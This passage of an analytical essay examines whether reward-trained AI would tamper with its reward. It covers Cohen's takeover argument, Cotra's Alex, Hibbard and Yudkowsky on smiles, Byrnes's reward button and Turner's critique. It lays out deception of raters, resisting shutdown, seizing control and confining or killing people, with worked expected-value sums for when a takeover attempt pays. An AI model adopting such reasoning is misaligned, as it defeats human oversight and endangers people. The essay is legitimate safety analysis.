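The first four assumptions imply that the agent will test its reward and discover that the signal is what counts. The last two imply that it will succeed against people who try to stop it. Cohen concludes that the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone is at least 39 per cent, using estimates he deliberately biases towards optimism. Of the 61 percentage points he allows for survival, 48 come from governments or other groups preventing people from running such agents, and only 10 from the possibility that every such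 agent violates at least one of the assumptions.

### Whether the agent would test its reward

The main objection to the first assumption is that a system can earn a great deal of reward without thinking about reward. A chess program can be superhuman while trying only to win at chess. Cohen accepts this for chess, but says that an agent playing a long series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each, would have to use its first attempts at each game to find out what raises the score, and the rest to raise it. He argues that an agent with this ability would use it elsewhere too, because many valuable jobs also require learning what counts as success while doing them.

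The example shows that a very capable agent must be able to learn from its reward, but it is less convincing evidence of what the agent would do if it could cheat. A person can learn how a game works from the score without wanting to edit it. Some critics go further and doubt that training produces agents that aim at reward at all.

The second assumption concerns whether the agent can expect to gain more reward from a test than it loses by running it. To use invented numbers, suppose the agent now receives a reward of 0.7 a day, and could receive 1 a day by controlling the camera if the proximal hypothesis is right. It gives that hypothesis a probability of p, plans over N days, and would lose one day's reward by running the test. If taking control afterwards loses it no further reward, the test is worthwhile when 0.3 × p × N exceeds 0.7. If p is 1 per cent, the agent must plan over more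 than about 233 days for the test to be worthwhile. If it plans over only five days, p must be above about 47 per cent.

The best counterexample to this assumption is a pessimistic agent that Cohen designed. It judges each plan by the worst result that any of its plausible models predicts, so it avoids trying anything very new. Developers also often keep a trained system close to imitating humans, which might violate the assumption by accident. Cohen replies that nobody is likely to build his pessimistic agent unintentionally, and that staying close to human behaviour will become much less useful once reinforcement learning generally outperforms humans. The second reply is a forecast about what developers will want. Cohen also gives a 40 per cent chance that the assumption fails for at least two-fifths of such agents.

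The third assumption fails for a chess program, as Cohen agrees. "Reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a hypothesis that includes planet Earth, a computer and a memory cell that records who won. In the kind of prior that AIXI uses, each extra bit needed to state a hypothesis halves its weight. A hypothesis that needs thirty extra bits is therefore about a billion times less likely, and testing it would be a waste of time. But the difference in complexity should be smaller for an agent that works in the real world. Such an agent needs a detailed model of computers, cameras and people to do its job, so the proximal hypothesis adds little to that model.

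One of Cohen's interviewers suggested that designers could create the missing bias by repeatedly holding false numbers in front of the camera during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. But the agent could then adopt the hypothesis that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. That hypothesis is only slightly more complicated than the original proximal hypothesis. Cohen thinks a series of such measures might eventually make the proximal hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and he would like to see research on this approach.

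Designers could try to make the fourth assumption false by making tests hard to carry out, for example by guarding the camera and its cable. Cohen answers that only the easiest test matters, and that an agent cleverer than its designers may well find one they overlooked. This is a good answer about physical barriers, but a test can also be risky for the agent, because operators who see it holding a card in front of its own camera may switch it off. The agent therefore needs a test that is both easy and inconspicuous.

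A system that stops learning after training can't benefit from a later test. Cohen expects few developers to accept this limitation, because learning during use is so valuable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a trained agent goes on acting to maximise the rewards it learned to anticipate, even if none arrive once it is in use. That would make such a system dangerous only if it had learned during training to see the signal as the source of reward.

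### Why the agent would not stop at the camera

Cohen's interviewers pressed him on why an agent would take over the world when writing a high number into its own memory seems much easier. He replied that people would notice the system had stopped working and shut it down, perhaps the next day. An agent with a long horizon would then lose almost all of its possible reward, so it would also have to stop people from switching it off or overwriting its memory.

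This also answers Hutter's earlier doubt that AIXI would take the equivalent of drugs. A drug addict harms his ability to look after himself, but the University of Oxford's research summary, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, points out that an agent that controls its reward signal need not become less capable. It could plan as well as before, and its only remaining task would be to protect the signal.

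That task has no natural end. Suppose the agent expects maximal reward every day for a million years, with a one-in-a-million chance of losing all of it. Reducing the risk to one in ten million adds about 330 days' worth of expected reward. The agent would therefore build a defence against comets if doing so reduced the risk by that much, since using energy doesn't lower its reward. Cohen concludes that it would compete with people for all available energy, including the energy they need to grow food.

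If designers subtracted a penalty for energy use from the reward, an agent that controlled its reward signal could remove the penalty, because it would arrive through the same signal. A short planning horizon works better, because an agent that plans for a week has little to gain from a comet defence. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent should not behave in this way.

Whether an agent could carry out such a plan depends on the fifth assumption, which seems the weakest of the six. An interviewer noted that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agrees that it is hard and does not think a human-level AI could do it, though such an AI might help build a more capable one. But even for a superhuman agent, it is a large step from "no conceivable argument rules this out" to "this is probably possible". Cohen's best argument for that step is that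 an agent with many kinds of action has many possible plans, and people would have to block every one. He allows an exception for an agent confined to a sealed room with its operator, where it might be feasible to prove safety.

The sixth assumption is plausible for one agent against unaided humans, but people could have other AI systems on their side. Cohen replies that if those systems are also long-term reward maximisers, they too would want to control their own rewards. The stronger agent could offer them maximal reward forever in exchange for not interfering, and they would have no reason to refuse. Two equally powerful agents could make a similar deal, because defending against comets would protect both agents' reward signals. The reply is weaker if the other systems have short horizons or narrow tasks, since a promise of reward in the distant future would be worth little to them. They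 would also need reason to believe that the stronger agent would keep its promise.

### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

The magic box is a single example, but Everitt and colleagues offer a more general way to check whether an agent could gain by influencing its feedback. They draw a *causal influence diagram*, in which squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent its rewards and circles represent everything else. Solid arrows run from causes to effects.

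An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it is able to cause the event and the event would in turn increase its observed reward. In the diagram, influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards. For a chatbot whose reward is a user's daily rating, two such paths are:

- today's reply → the user's situation tomorrow → tomorrow's rating
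- today's reply → the user's standards tomorrow → tomorrow's rating

The developer wants the chatbot to earn its ratings by improving the user's situation. But a chatbot that maximises its total ratings has no reason to prefer doing that to changing the user's standards. The grid world with rocks and diamonds has the same structure, except that the agent can change the reward's settings rather than a user's standards.

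Everitt and colleagues conclude only that a standard reinforcement learning agent *may* have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot establish one, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another, and the actual effect may be zero. For example, the user's standards might never change, or he might already give top marks to everything, in which case the chatbot couldn't gain by changing him.

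Suppose instead that the ratings come from a panel that assesses the user's situation and never talks to the chatbot. If the user's standards have no other effect on the panel's ratings, they cannot affect the reward, so the chatbot gains nothing by changing them, however capable it is. The case is different when something can affect the reward only through the agent's own later decisions. For example, if a user's complaint affects only the chatbot's next reply and never counts towards its score, the chatbot may gain by getting a clearer complaint, but not by suppressing it.

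These conclusions depend on an accurate diagram. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that it is often unclear which quantities and arrows correctly describe a real training process. For the short-horizon learners that Krueger and colleagues studied, a diagram of a single round would have shown no incentive to influence later rounds, because it would have left out the procedure that copied the most successful learners. Examining a network's internal activity may help to choose the right quantities. Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite agents trained to play capture-the-flag whose internal activity tracked important features of the game, such as the status of the flag.

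### When taking control would pay

Even where an incentive exists, an agent may do better by serving people honestly. Suppose honest service earns 0.7 a day. Seizing control costs 30 days without reward, and then earns 1 a day with probability q and nothing otherwise. Over N days, honest service earns 0.7N and an attempt to seize control earns q(N − 30) on average. The attempt pays if

q(N − 30) > 0.7N.

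Over 100 days or fewer, the attempt never yields more expected reward than honest behaviour, because even certain success can't make up for the lost month. Over 1,000 days, it yields more if its chance of success is above about 72 per cent. The chance must be above 70 per cent however long the horizon. The table gives the chance of success needed for three levels of reward for honest behaviour.

| Horizon in days | Honest pay 0.5 | Honest pay 0.7 | Honest pay 0.9 |
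|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | never pays | never pays |
| 200 | 59% | 82% | never pays |
| 365 | 54% | 76% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 72% | 93% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 70% | 90% |

As with the feed that made its user dependent, the horizon mainly has to be long enough to recover the initial loss. Beyond that, the decision depends on whether the chance of success exceeds the reward for behaving honestly. An agent that discounts future rewards behaves similarly. With a daily discount factor of γ and no end date, the attempt is worthwhile if qγ³⁰ is greater than 0.7, which is impossible when γ is below about 0.988.

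An agent that earns its reward by doing what people ask will get less than the maximum, because people sometimes ask for things it can't do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the agent to a grizzly bear that performs for fish. Once the bear understands where the fish come from, it has no reason to keep performing. Giving higher rewards for doing what people ask reduces the agent's incentive to take control of its feedback, but a developer who gave the maximum for everything would no longer be training the agent to do anything in particular.

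The calculation so far may understate the risk of honest service. Suppose that each day of honest service carries a one-in-a-thousand chance that people shut the agent down permanently, and that successfully seizing control removes this risk. Over 1,000 days, honest service is then worth about 443 instead of 700, and an attempt to seize control is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 46 per cent. Over 10,000 days, a 7 per cent chance is enough. Over long periods, an agent may therefore gain more from securing its reward than from increasing it.

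The consequences of failure matter just as much. If the reward for honest service is again assumed to be secure, but an agent that fails loses only the 30 days and then goes back to earning 0.7, the chance of success needed to make an attempt worthwhile over 1,000 days falls from 72 to about 7 per cent. Honest service is therefore the better choice in large part because people can notice an attempt and permanently stop the agent.

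These numbers are invented, and nobody knows what q would be for a real system. The comparison also leaves out a third option, in which an agent that expects its chances to improve serves honestly for now and makes its attempt later.

### A model trained on human ratings

Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) presents a version of the argument in which waiting is central. Cotra replaces the idealised agent with a neural network called Alex. A fictional company, Magma, trains Alex on a wide variety of tasks by reinforcement learning, using human feedback and other measures of performance. Magma first keeps Alex in the lab, then deploys many copies to do scientific research in the outside world and continues to train them on the results.

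She assumes that AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training is enough to produce models that can automate research, and that the companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. If all three assumptions hold, she thinks a takeover is more likely than not. She adopts the two assumptions about companies to find out what would happen without further countermeasures, and doesn't claim that companies will race or neglect safety.

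Alex's training makes it good at planning and gives it a detailed understanding of its own situation, including how Magma trains it and how its human raters think. The raters make systematic mistakes, so a deceptive answer sometimes scores higher than an honest one. Since Alex can tell when, training pushes it to deceive people in those cases and to appear safe the rest of the time. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". The flattery in the GPT-4o update probably exploited such mistakes, but the model showed no sign of planning.

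In the lab, Alex can do only limited damage. Once its copies work in the outside world, they have more ways to get reward, such as altering records, threatening the people who supply the ratings, or editing the reward directly and preventing anyone from changing it back. People also understand less and less of what the copies are doing. In the calculation above, q is close to zero in the lab and rises after deployment. Alex can therefore switch from serving people to seizing control of its feedback without any change in its goal, and its good behaviour in the lab would not have revealed the danger.

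Unlike Cohen's argument, Cotra's does not require Alex to care about reward. If training gave Alex some other long-term goal, control would still protect it from interference and provide resources for pursuing that goal. This makes her argument harder to rebut, because it does not depend on the agent's theory of where reward comes from. But it does require Alex to have a long-term goal that control would help it achieve, and it is uncertain whether training on ratings would produce one.

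Cotra also considers what happens if people stop an attempt in time. Under her assumptions, Magma gives Alex a large negative reward, which she expects to make Alex more patient and calculating, so that later warning signs are harder to see. A company that stopped using Alex after the failed attempt would be in a much better position, but her third assumption rules this out.

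## Whether people would be confined, altered, replaced or left alone

If an attempt like Alex's succeeds, a powerful AI takes control of the feedback that determines its reward. How it then treats the people who supplied that feedback depends on what the reward refers to. If the reward is a number in a computer, the AI no longer needs them. It still needs people if only a living person can produce the reward, but it doesn't need their consent. Thought experiments from the past 25 years reach different outcomes largely because they assume different rewards.

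### Smiling faces

One of these thought experiments began as a proposal in Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). Engineers would train simple machines to recognise people's expressions of happiness, then build these recognisers into a far more intelligent AI as the source of its reward.

Hibbard wanted the AI to value each person as a mother values each of her children, and he warned against simply maximising average happiness. If three people have happiness scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.6, but it rises to 0.85 if the third person dies. He also anticipated something close to confinement, in which a machine that wanted to be with people might force its company on them, so he suggested rewarding it when people want to be with it. This removes the reason to lock anyone in, but it also rewards the AI for changing people until they want its company.

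Yudkowsky objected that such an AI could get more reward by replacing people. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes and answers an email in which Yudkowsky predicted "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". In later versions of the objection, the AI fills the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces.

Hibbard replied that an intelligent mind learns what happiness depends on, such as family, food, freedom and friends. He wrote that he values the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but has never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that the story contradicts itself because it requires an AI that is clever enough to control a galaxy but cannot tell a smiley from a human face.

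According to Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, the AI could tell a human smile from a molecular smiley. The outcome depends on whether the recogniser that supplies its reward counts the smiley as a smile. Nobody corrects the recogniser on this point during training, because the AI can't yet make molecular smileys. By the time it can, the reward from a vast number of them outweighs people's frowns.

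Yudkowsky supports this with a counting argument in *Magical Categories* (2008). A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. Each way of sorting them into smiles and non-smiles is a different concept of a smile, and there are 2^(2^65,536) such concepts. With only four pixels, there are 16 possible images and 65,536 ways to sort them. If a trainer labels ten of these images, the other six can still be sorted in 2^6 = 64 ways. Which of the 64 the system learns depends on how its learning method generalises.

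The counting argument shows that labels alone don't determine how the recogniser will classify new cases. But learning methods strongly favour some ways of sorting over others, so the argument doesn't establish that a molecular smiley is a likely mistake. Hibbard had reason to think that better recognisers would avoid this error.

Yudkowsky points out that even with a perfect recogniser, an AI rewarded for real human smiles could wire people's faces into a permanent smile and then make copies. Hibbard conceded a similar point in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), where he calls the argument about smiley faces moot. Both men now thought that the original reward would give an AI a reason to alter people, though they still disagreed about the smiley faces. In his later book, Hibbard also tries to prevent an AI from creating new people who are easier to please.

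### The sponsor, the button and the chatbot

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this kind of failure *perverse instantiation*, in which an AI achieves the goal its designers stated, but by means they did not foresee and would reject. John Danaher, writing for the think tank IEET, summarises Bostrom's examples. An AI with the goal of making people smile could paralyse their facial muscles in a grin. If the designers forbid it to touch those muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to making people happy, it could put electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

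In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first, it can do this only by giving useful answers, being good company and earning money. It gets better at this as it becomes more capable, and eventually works out that implanting electrodes in his brain would be more reliable. The sponsor is better protected against replacement than most people in these stories, because if the goal refers to him in particular, the AI can't substitute a mannequin and has a reason to keep him alive. It has no reason to confine him, since he would not try to leave once he had the electrodes.

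In *Reward button alignment* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers an AI whose reward comes from a physical button on a wall. After a few presses, the AI wants people to press the button, and they promise to do so in return for work. Byrnes's example is an AI given $100,000 to turn into $1 billion. Its owner withdraws the money, then waits a year before pressing the button, to check for crimes and other tricks. Byrnes thinks an AI could do a lot of useful work under this arrangement, but only while it can't take the button or manipulate the person who presses it. He calls the plan terrible, and analyses it because he expects people to try it.

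Byrnes lists several things the AI might do once it has power. It might force people to press its reward button over and over, or drug or brainwash them into wanting to. It might build a robot to press the button, or build more buttons and connect them all to itself. It would probably want to kill most or all people so that nobody could interfere. Or it might "domesticate" humans into a similar-looking species that presses buttons enthusiastically.

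How the AI would treat people depends on which goal it has learned. Suppose a person rewards it by pressing a button. Each press sends the reward signal, pushes the button down and is made by a human, so the AI could have learned to pursue any of the three. If its goal is the signal, it can bypass the button, and if its goal is for the button to be down, it can use a robot to press it. It has a lasting use for people only if its goal is for a human to press the button.

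Mink, the chatbot trained to delight its users, has a reason to confine people because its reward depends on what they feel and do. It could drug users to delight them and cage them to keep them from ending the conversation. An AI that cared only about its recorded reward could write the record itself instead.

### Five rewards and their cheapest maximum

For each of five rewards, the table shows the state that would keep the reward as high as possible using the fewest resources. It assumes that the AI can do anything physically possible and has no goal besides maximising the reward. The entries are inferences from the definitions of the rewards, not experimental results.

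| What the reward refers to | Cheapest maximising state | What people are for |
|---|---|---|
| A number in memory | The highest number the memory can hold, in a well-guarded computer | Nothing |
| A pressed button | A weight or a robot arm on the button | Nothing |
| A button pressed by a human | A few captive or altered people who press it, with spares | Pressing |
| Minutes of human conversation | Imitation people if they count, otherwise as many real people as possible, kept talking | Talking, unless imitations count |
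| A human's considered endorsement | People altered or bred to approve of everything, or copies of one who does | Approving |

Confinement is a distinct prediction only if the AI's goal includes a living human and the AI can't easily imitate one. The first two rewards don't meet the first condition. The fourth may not meet the second, since simulated users like those of Williams and colleagues are already easy to produce. An AI rewarded for minutes of conversation, with no check on who was talking, would therefore get more reward from simulated users even with present technology.

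The third reward rules out robots but doesn't specify what counts as human. Yudkowsky's counting argument also applies here. An AI that learned "a human presses the button" from examples of ordinary people in an office has seen no borderline cases, so it might count something much simpler than a person as human, such as a mindless body with a working finger.

How many people the AI would keep depends on whether its reward has an upper limit. Suppose it gets one unit of reward on each day that a human presses a button, however many times the button is pressed. One person could then earn it the full reward. If it keeps three captives, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing to press on a given day, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. The AI would therefore need only a few of the world's eight billion people to supply its reward.

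A reward based on total minutes has no such limit. Each additional person awake for 16 hours a day can add as many as 960 minutes to the daily total, so the AI would gain from having as many people as it could feed. It would also gain from having more buttons, if it can build them and their rewards are added together.

Rewarding an AI for people's endorsement relies on their judgement instead of measurements of their behaviour, but it may not be safer. Hibbard moved towards this in 2004, when he proposed that the AI's idea of happiness should itself depend on people's agreement. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* that the AI could then mass-produce things that resemble programmers and that say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

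Requiring considered endorsement for the reward would rule out a mannequin that repeats one sentence, but not a person whose beliefs and wishes the AI has changed so that he still approves after a week's reflection. Captives are also unlikely to approve sincerely. So as a reward tracks approval more closely, an AI gains less from confining people and more from changing them, as with a man who happily spends six hours a day with his chatbot.

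### Why captivity might not last

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares give a general argument against the idea that an AI would keep people because they are useful to it. Their example is an AI that values symmetry. One might hope that it would look after humans, because they have symmetrical bodies and make symmetrical things, such as car wheels.

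The argument against this hope is that the AI could rearrange the atoms in a human body into something more symmetrical. If its notion of symmetry somehow favoured humans, it could still do better by repeatedly cloning the most symmetrical one or by engineering improved humans. Even if its goal required ordinary humans, it would probably store them in something like a farm, because that would take fewer resources than letting them run around.

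The comparison with farming covers confinement, alteration and replacement. People who want eggs have no cheaper source than chickens, so factory farms keep chickens in terrible conditions. Farmers have also bred hens that lay faster than those of a thousand years ago, and some meat chickens with breasts so large that the birds cannot walk. Farmers treat cattle less impersonally, but still decide which animals may mate. Several companies are now trying to make beef without cows, and if they succeed, there will be far fewer cows.

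People have therefore confined and altered chickens, and may replace cows. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to conversation, arguing that even an AI that wanted the kinds of truths humans tend to express could get more of them without keeping humans to talk. This undermines a literal reading of Mink's cages, because people in cages need food, sleep and medical care, while a machine that produced equally good conversation would need only electricity.

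The argument makes lasting confinement less likely, but it doesn't imply that people would be safe. An AI that no longer needs its captives wouldn't necessarily have a reason to free them, and it might kill them or stop feeding them.

The claim that confining people is "not the most efficient solution" is less reassuring about temporary confinement than about permanent confinement, because it describes where an all-powerful AI would end up and gives little indication of how long it would take to get there. Farmers have kept chickens for thousands of years because nobody had a better way to make eggs. An AI that had only just taken control might likewise depend on people to press its reward button or run the power stations until it had built reliable machines. Even a few decades of captivity would be most of a lifetime for the people confined.

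Inefficiency alone also doesn't imply that people would die. A powerful AI that cared about people a little could spare the resources to look after them, just as pet owners feed cats that catch no mice. Yudkowsky and Soares recognise this, and in *Its Favorite Things*, another part of the supplement, they combine the efficiency argument with a second claim, that an AI is unlikely to care about people even a small amount. Their conclusion depends heavily on this second claim, which the comparison with farms doesn't establish. The comparison does show that being useful doesn't by itself get animals treated well. Some farms have improved because people with some power cared about the chickens, not because they wanted more eggs.

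How much suffering a lasting farm would involve also depends on the reward. Byrnes thinks the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale is very low for an AI whose goal is to have its button pressed. That seems right if one button and a few pressers are enough. It is less clear if the reward is an uncapped count of minutes of human conversation and the AI accepts only living people, because each additional captive would then add to the reward.

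### Whether the AI would leave people alone

One argument that people would be left alone is that an AI holding its own reward button could press it without their help. It wouldn't need to rule people, and attacking them would put its control of the button at risk. It could even take the button and a large power supply into deep space, where nobody would go looking for it.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a broader version of this objection, which *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, quotes. He argues that being intelligent is not the same as wanting something, and that writers who expect AI to depose its masters project the psychology of dominant males onto it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence brings a lust for power, but the button scenario requires only that people could take the button away.

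People would remain a threat to the AI because they might find it and switch it off, or build another powerful AI, having already built one. A rival is the greater danger to an AI far stronger than any human, because the rival could be its equal.

Whether this makes an attack worthwhile depends on which option is riskier for the AI. Suppose that leaving people alone carries a 1 in 1,000 chance that they or a later AI will eventually take the button. If an attack has a 1 in 100 chance of losing the button, leaving people alone is ten times safer. If that chance is 1 in a million, attacking is a thousand times safer. An AI only somewhat stronger than humanity might therefore leave people alone, while one with overwhelming power would remove the threat, unless that power also made people harmless to it.

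The AI would also have options between departure and extermination. It could let people live but destroy their advanced computers and watch for attempts to build new ones. People would lose much of their freedom, even though the AI would not seek feedback from them. But guarding eight billion people indefinitely would take resources, and an AI that placed no value on their lives would compare those resources only with the resources and risk involved in killing them.

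An AI could also come into conflict with people over resources because, as Cohen argued, protecting a reward signal for a very long time can use unlimited energy. Bostrom calls the general problem *infrastructure profusion*, in which an AI turns everything within reach into equipment for a goal that sounds modest. Giving the AI a fixed target would not necessarily prevent this. In an example quoted in IEET's summary, an AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips can never be quite certain that it has made them, so it keeps making more and checking its count.

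This reason applies even if people are no threat. Sparing them would take few resources, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but an AI that cared only about its reward would gain nothing by giving up even those.

Some rewards support the objection. One is a reward with a short horizon, which Cohen accepts as an exception. Another is a reward for reaching a state once and for all, with nothing further to gain from staying in it. A third is a reward that consists only of penalties. Suppose the AI gets −1 on a bad day and 0 on a good one, and a day on which it is switched off counts as 0. Being switched off then earns the maximum forever, so people who threaten to switch it off don't threaten its reward. An AI that gets +1 on a good day, by contrast, loses that reward for every day it is off. Adding or subtracting one point a day can therefore determine whether an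 AI has a motive to protect itself from people, though the change would hardly matter to an AI that could never be switched off.

### Why the outcome is hard to predict

The table assumes that an AI wants exactly what its reward refers to and knows the cheapest way to get it. Byrnes doubts that anyone can predict an AI's choices so neatly, even in the simple case of the button. The kind of AI he has in mind chooses plans with a *value function*, a learned estimate of how good each situation is. It corrects these estimates by *temporal difference learning*, which in its simplest form is

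V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the current situation, r is the reward received, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next situation. As before, γ is the discount factor, and α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. If the outcome is better than estimated, the term in square brackets is positive and the estimate rises.

Suppose the AI has often seen people press the button and estimates the value of making them press it at 0.9. It has never seen a robot press it, and estimates the value of using one at 0.4. It would then choose to use people, although a robot would take fewer resources. If it tried the robot once, received a reward of 1 and expected no further reward, a learning rate α of 0.5 would raise its estimate for the robot to 0.7. Two more tries with the same result would raise the estimate to 0.925, and the AI would then choose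 the robot.

Experience tends to bring an AI's wants into line with its reward. A commenter on Byrnes's article doubted this, since drug addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, or to find a better one. Byrnes replied that addicts have many competing drives, whereas the designers of his imagined AI would remove such drives from it beforehand. The AI might still start out wanting other red buttons pressed, but pressing them would bring no reward.

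This kind of correction works only for mistakes the AI can recover from. One of the two exceptions Byrnes names is irreversible action, such as an AI modifying itself. Killing everyone would also be irreversible. If the AI did so because it expected a robot to press the button just as well, and the button turned out to respond only to a living hand, the AI would discover its mistake too late to correct it.

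The other exception is deliberate avoidance. People who have never taken heroin may refuse to try it because they know it would change what they want. An AI that wanted humans to press its button might refuse to let a robot press it for the same reason. It would then never learn that the robot was just as rewarding, and might keep humans captive long after a robot became more efficient.

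## Whether trained systems pursue reward at all

Most of these scenarios assume that training on a reward can produce an AI that pursues the reward, or at least the event that triggers it. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputes this in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues that reward strengthens the computation that preceded it, so an AI comes to pursue the things it was dealing with when the reward arrived.

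His main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing information about rubbish and bins, and the button plays no part in its decisions. Each press therefore strengthens rules of thumb such as picking up any rubbish in view, and binning rubbish becomes the robot's goal.

The formula for a simple training method called policy gradient shows why reward need not become a goal. After the robot takes action a in situation s and earns reward R, the weights θ of its network change as follows:

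θ ← θ + α R ∇ log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives the action, ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely, and α is a small step size. With a positive reward, R affects only how far the weights move, and the network does not need R as an input. If the robot has binned rubbish a thousand times and never pressed the button itself, it has had a thousand updates that favour binning without any that directly favour pressing the button.

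Suppose the robot later becomes clever enough to work out what the button does. According to Turner, it would judge pressing the button by what it already cares about, which is binning rubbish. Each press would make it more likely to press again, and a robot that spent its days at the button would bin less rubbish, so it would leave the button alone. A robot that bumped into the button early in training might still get into the habit of pressing it, so Turner suggests keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effects.

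Real systems sometimes learn to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead.

When people supply the reward, though, the thing that accompanied it may be a human reaction. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings could come to care about users sounding pleased. It would then have a reason to manipulate users, even if it had no interest in editing the database of ratings. Turner's argument is therefore stronger against wireheading than against manipulation. It also leaves much of Cotra's argument intact, because hers requires only that Alex have some long-term goal that control would serve.

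### What the agent can see and when it learns

Byrnes, who analysed the AI with a reward button on the wall, expects that AI to want the button pressed. He thinks he and Turner disagree partly because they have different algorithms in mind. Turner's argument mostly concerns methods that adjust a policy directly, like the formula above. Byrnes has in mind an agent that predicts the results of its plans, uses a learned value function to choose a plan, and never stops learning.

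Such an agent can easily learn to want a visible button pressed, because a press comes immediately before every reward. Suppose the rubbish robot works this way and can see its trainer, who overlooks two in ten of its successes. A press always brings a reward of 1, while a binned item brings one only eight times in ten, so the robot's estimates settle near 1 for a press and near 0.8 for a binned item. It also learns that binning is worth nothing when the trainer has left the room. If it then thought of a way to get the button pressed without collecting rubbish, that plan would have the higher estimated value.

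If the trainer pressed the button out of sight, the robot would have no press to aim for, and its best available sign of reward would be an item in the bin. Byrnes agrees with Turner that an AI can come to value the task itself under these conditions. In his example, people pause an AI after it sends an email, score the email, and deliver the reward as they restart it. The AI never sees anyone react, so sending a good email becomes satisfying in itself.

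Byrnes still doesn't consider this safe. Hiding the button changes what the AI wants, but it doesn't correct the readers' mistakes. The score still depends on what they notice, so the AI may learn to value seeming to have done the task, and to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid misconduct.

He also distinguishes wanting the button pressed from wanting reward, much as a hungry person wants to eat without thinking about reward signals in the brain. He thinks his imagined AI probably wouldn't want reward as such, though he can't rule it out. Like Turner, he expects advanced AIs to want to keep their current values, so the two mainly disagree about what those values would be by the time the AI could protect them.

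Turner's robot does a single job, in which binning rubbish reliably goes with reward. Cohen answers this kind of objection with the example of an agent that has to learn many unfamiliar games. Collecting coins may help in one game and be fatal in the next, while the score means the same in all of them. The agent is therefore more likely to represent its reward, though not necessarily to want it.

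Turner, Byrnes and Cohen reach different conclusions, but all three allow the answer to depend on the learning algorithm, what the agent can see of its reward, and whether it keeps learning after deployment. Today's language models fall between their examples. Developers typically train them with policy-gradient methods and fix their weights before release, as in Turner's robot example. But a coding agent can often see test results, and sometimes the program that grades it, and its training text includes descriptions of how companies train such models.

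### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The *grader* is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. A model can be reward-seeking even if it seeks the grader's approval only to protect some other goal.

Cohen's point about unfamiliar games suggests that varied training could encourage systems to seek reward. Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours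 strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose an untrained model succeeds in 20 per cent of its attempts at a task by using a trick that works only for that kind of task, and in 1 per cent by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. It fails in the rest. If the developer trains it on one kind of task, the trick earns a reward twenty times as often as reasoning about the grader. If the developer spreads the same number of attempts over a hundred kinds of task, each with its own trick, the model uses each trick a hundredth as often. Reasoning about the grader works on every kind of task, so it now earns a reward five times as often as any single trick.

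The two are equally matched at twenty kinds of task. If reasoning about the grader were ten times rarer at the start, the developer would need two hundred. *Physics of RL* describes a similar relationship in a toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it is initially very unlikely. When variety and initial likelihood are both plotted on logarithmic scales, a roughly straight line separates the cases where reward-seeking dominates from those where it doesn't.

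However, working out what the user wants is also a general strategy, and it earns the same reward wherever the grader rewards what the user wants. Training on varied tasks discourages narrow tricks, but it favours pleasing the grader over helping the user only if the grader makes mistakes. If the grader rewards the wrong thing in 5 per cent of tasks, a model that always satisfies the grader scores 1 on average, while one that always helps the user scores 0.95. Training can amplify even this small advantage.

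When two motives lead to the same behaviour, reward can't select between them. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, also give weight to how likely each pattern of thought was to begin with. Their account is compatible with both Turner's view and his critics', since a model could start out much more disposed to help users than to think about graders. Experiments are needed to find out how strong that disposition is and whether training overcomes it.

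### What models learn from cheating

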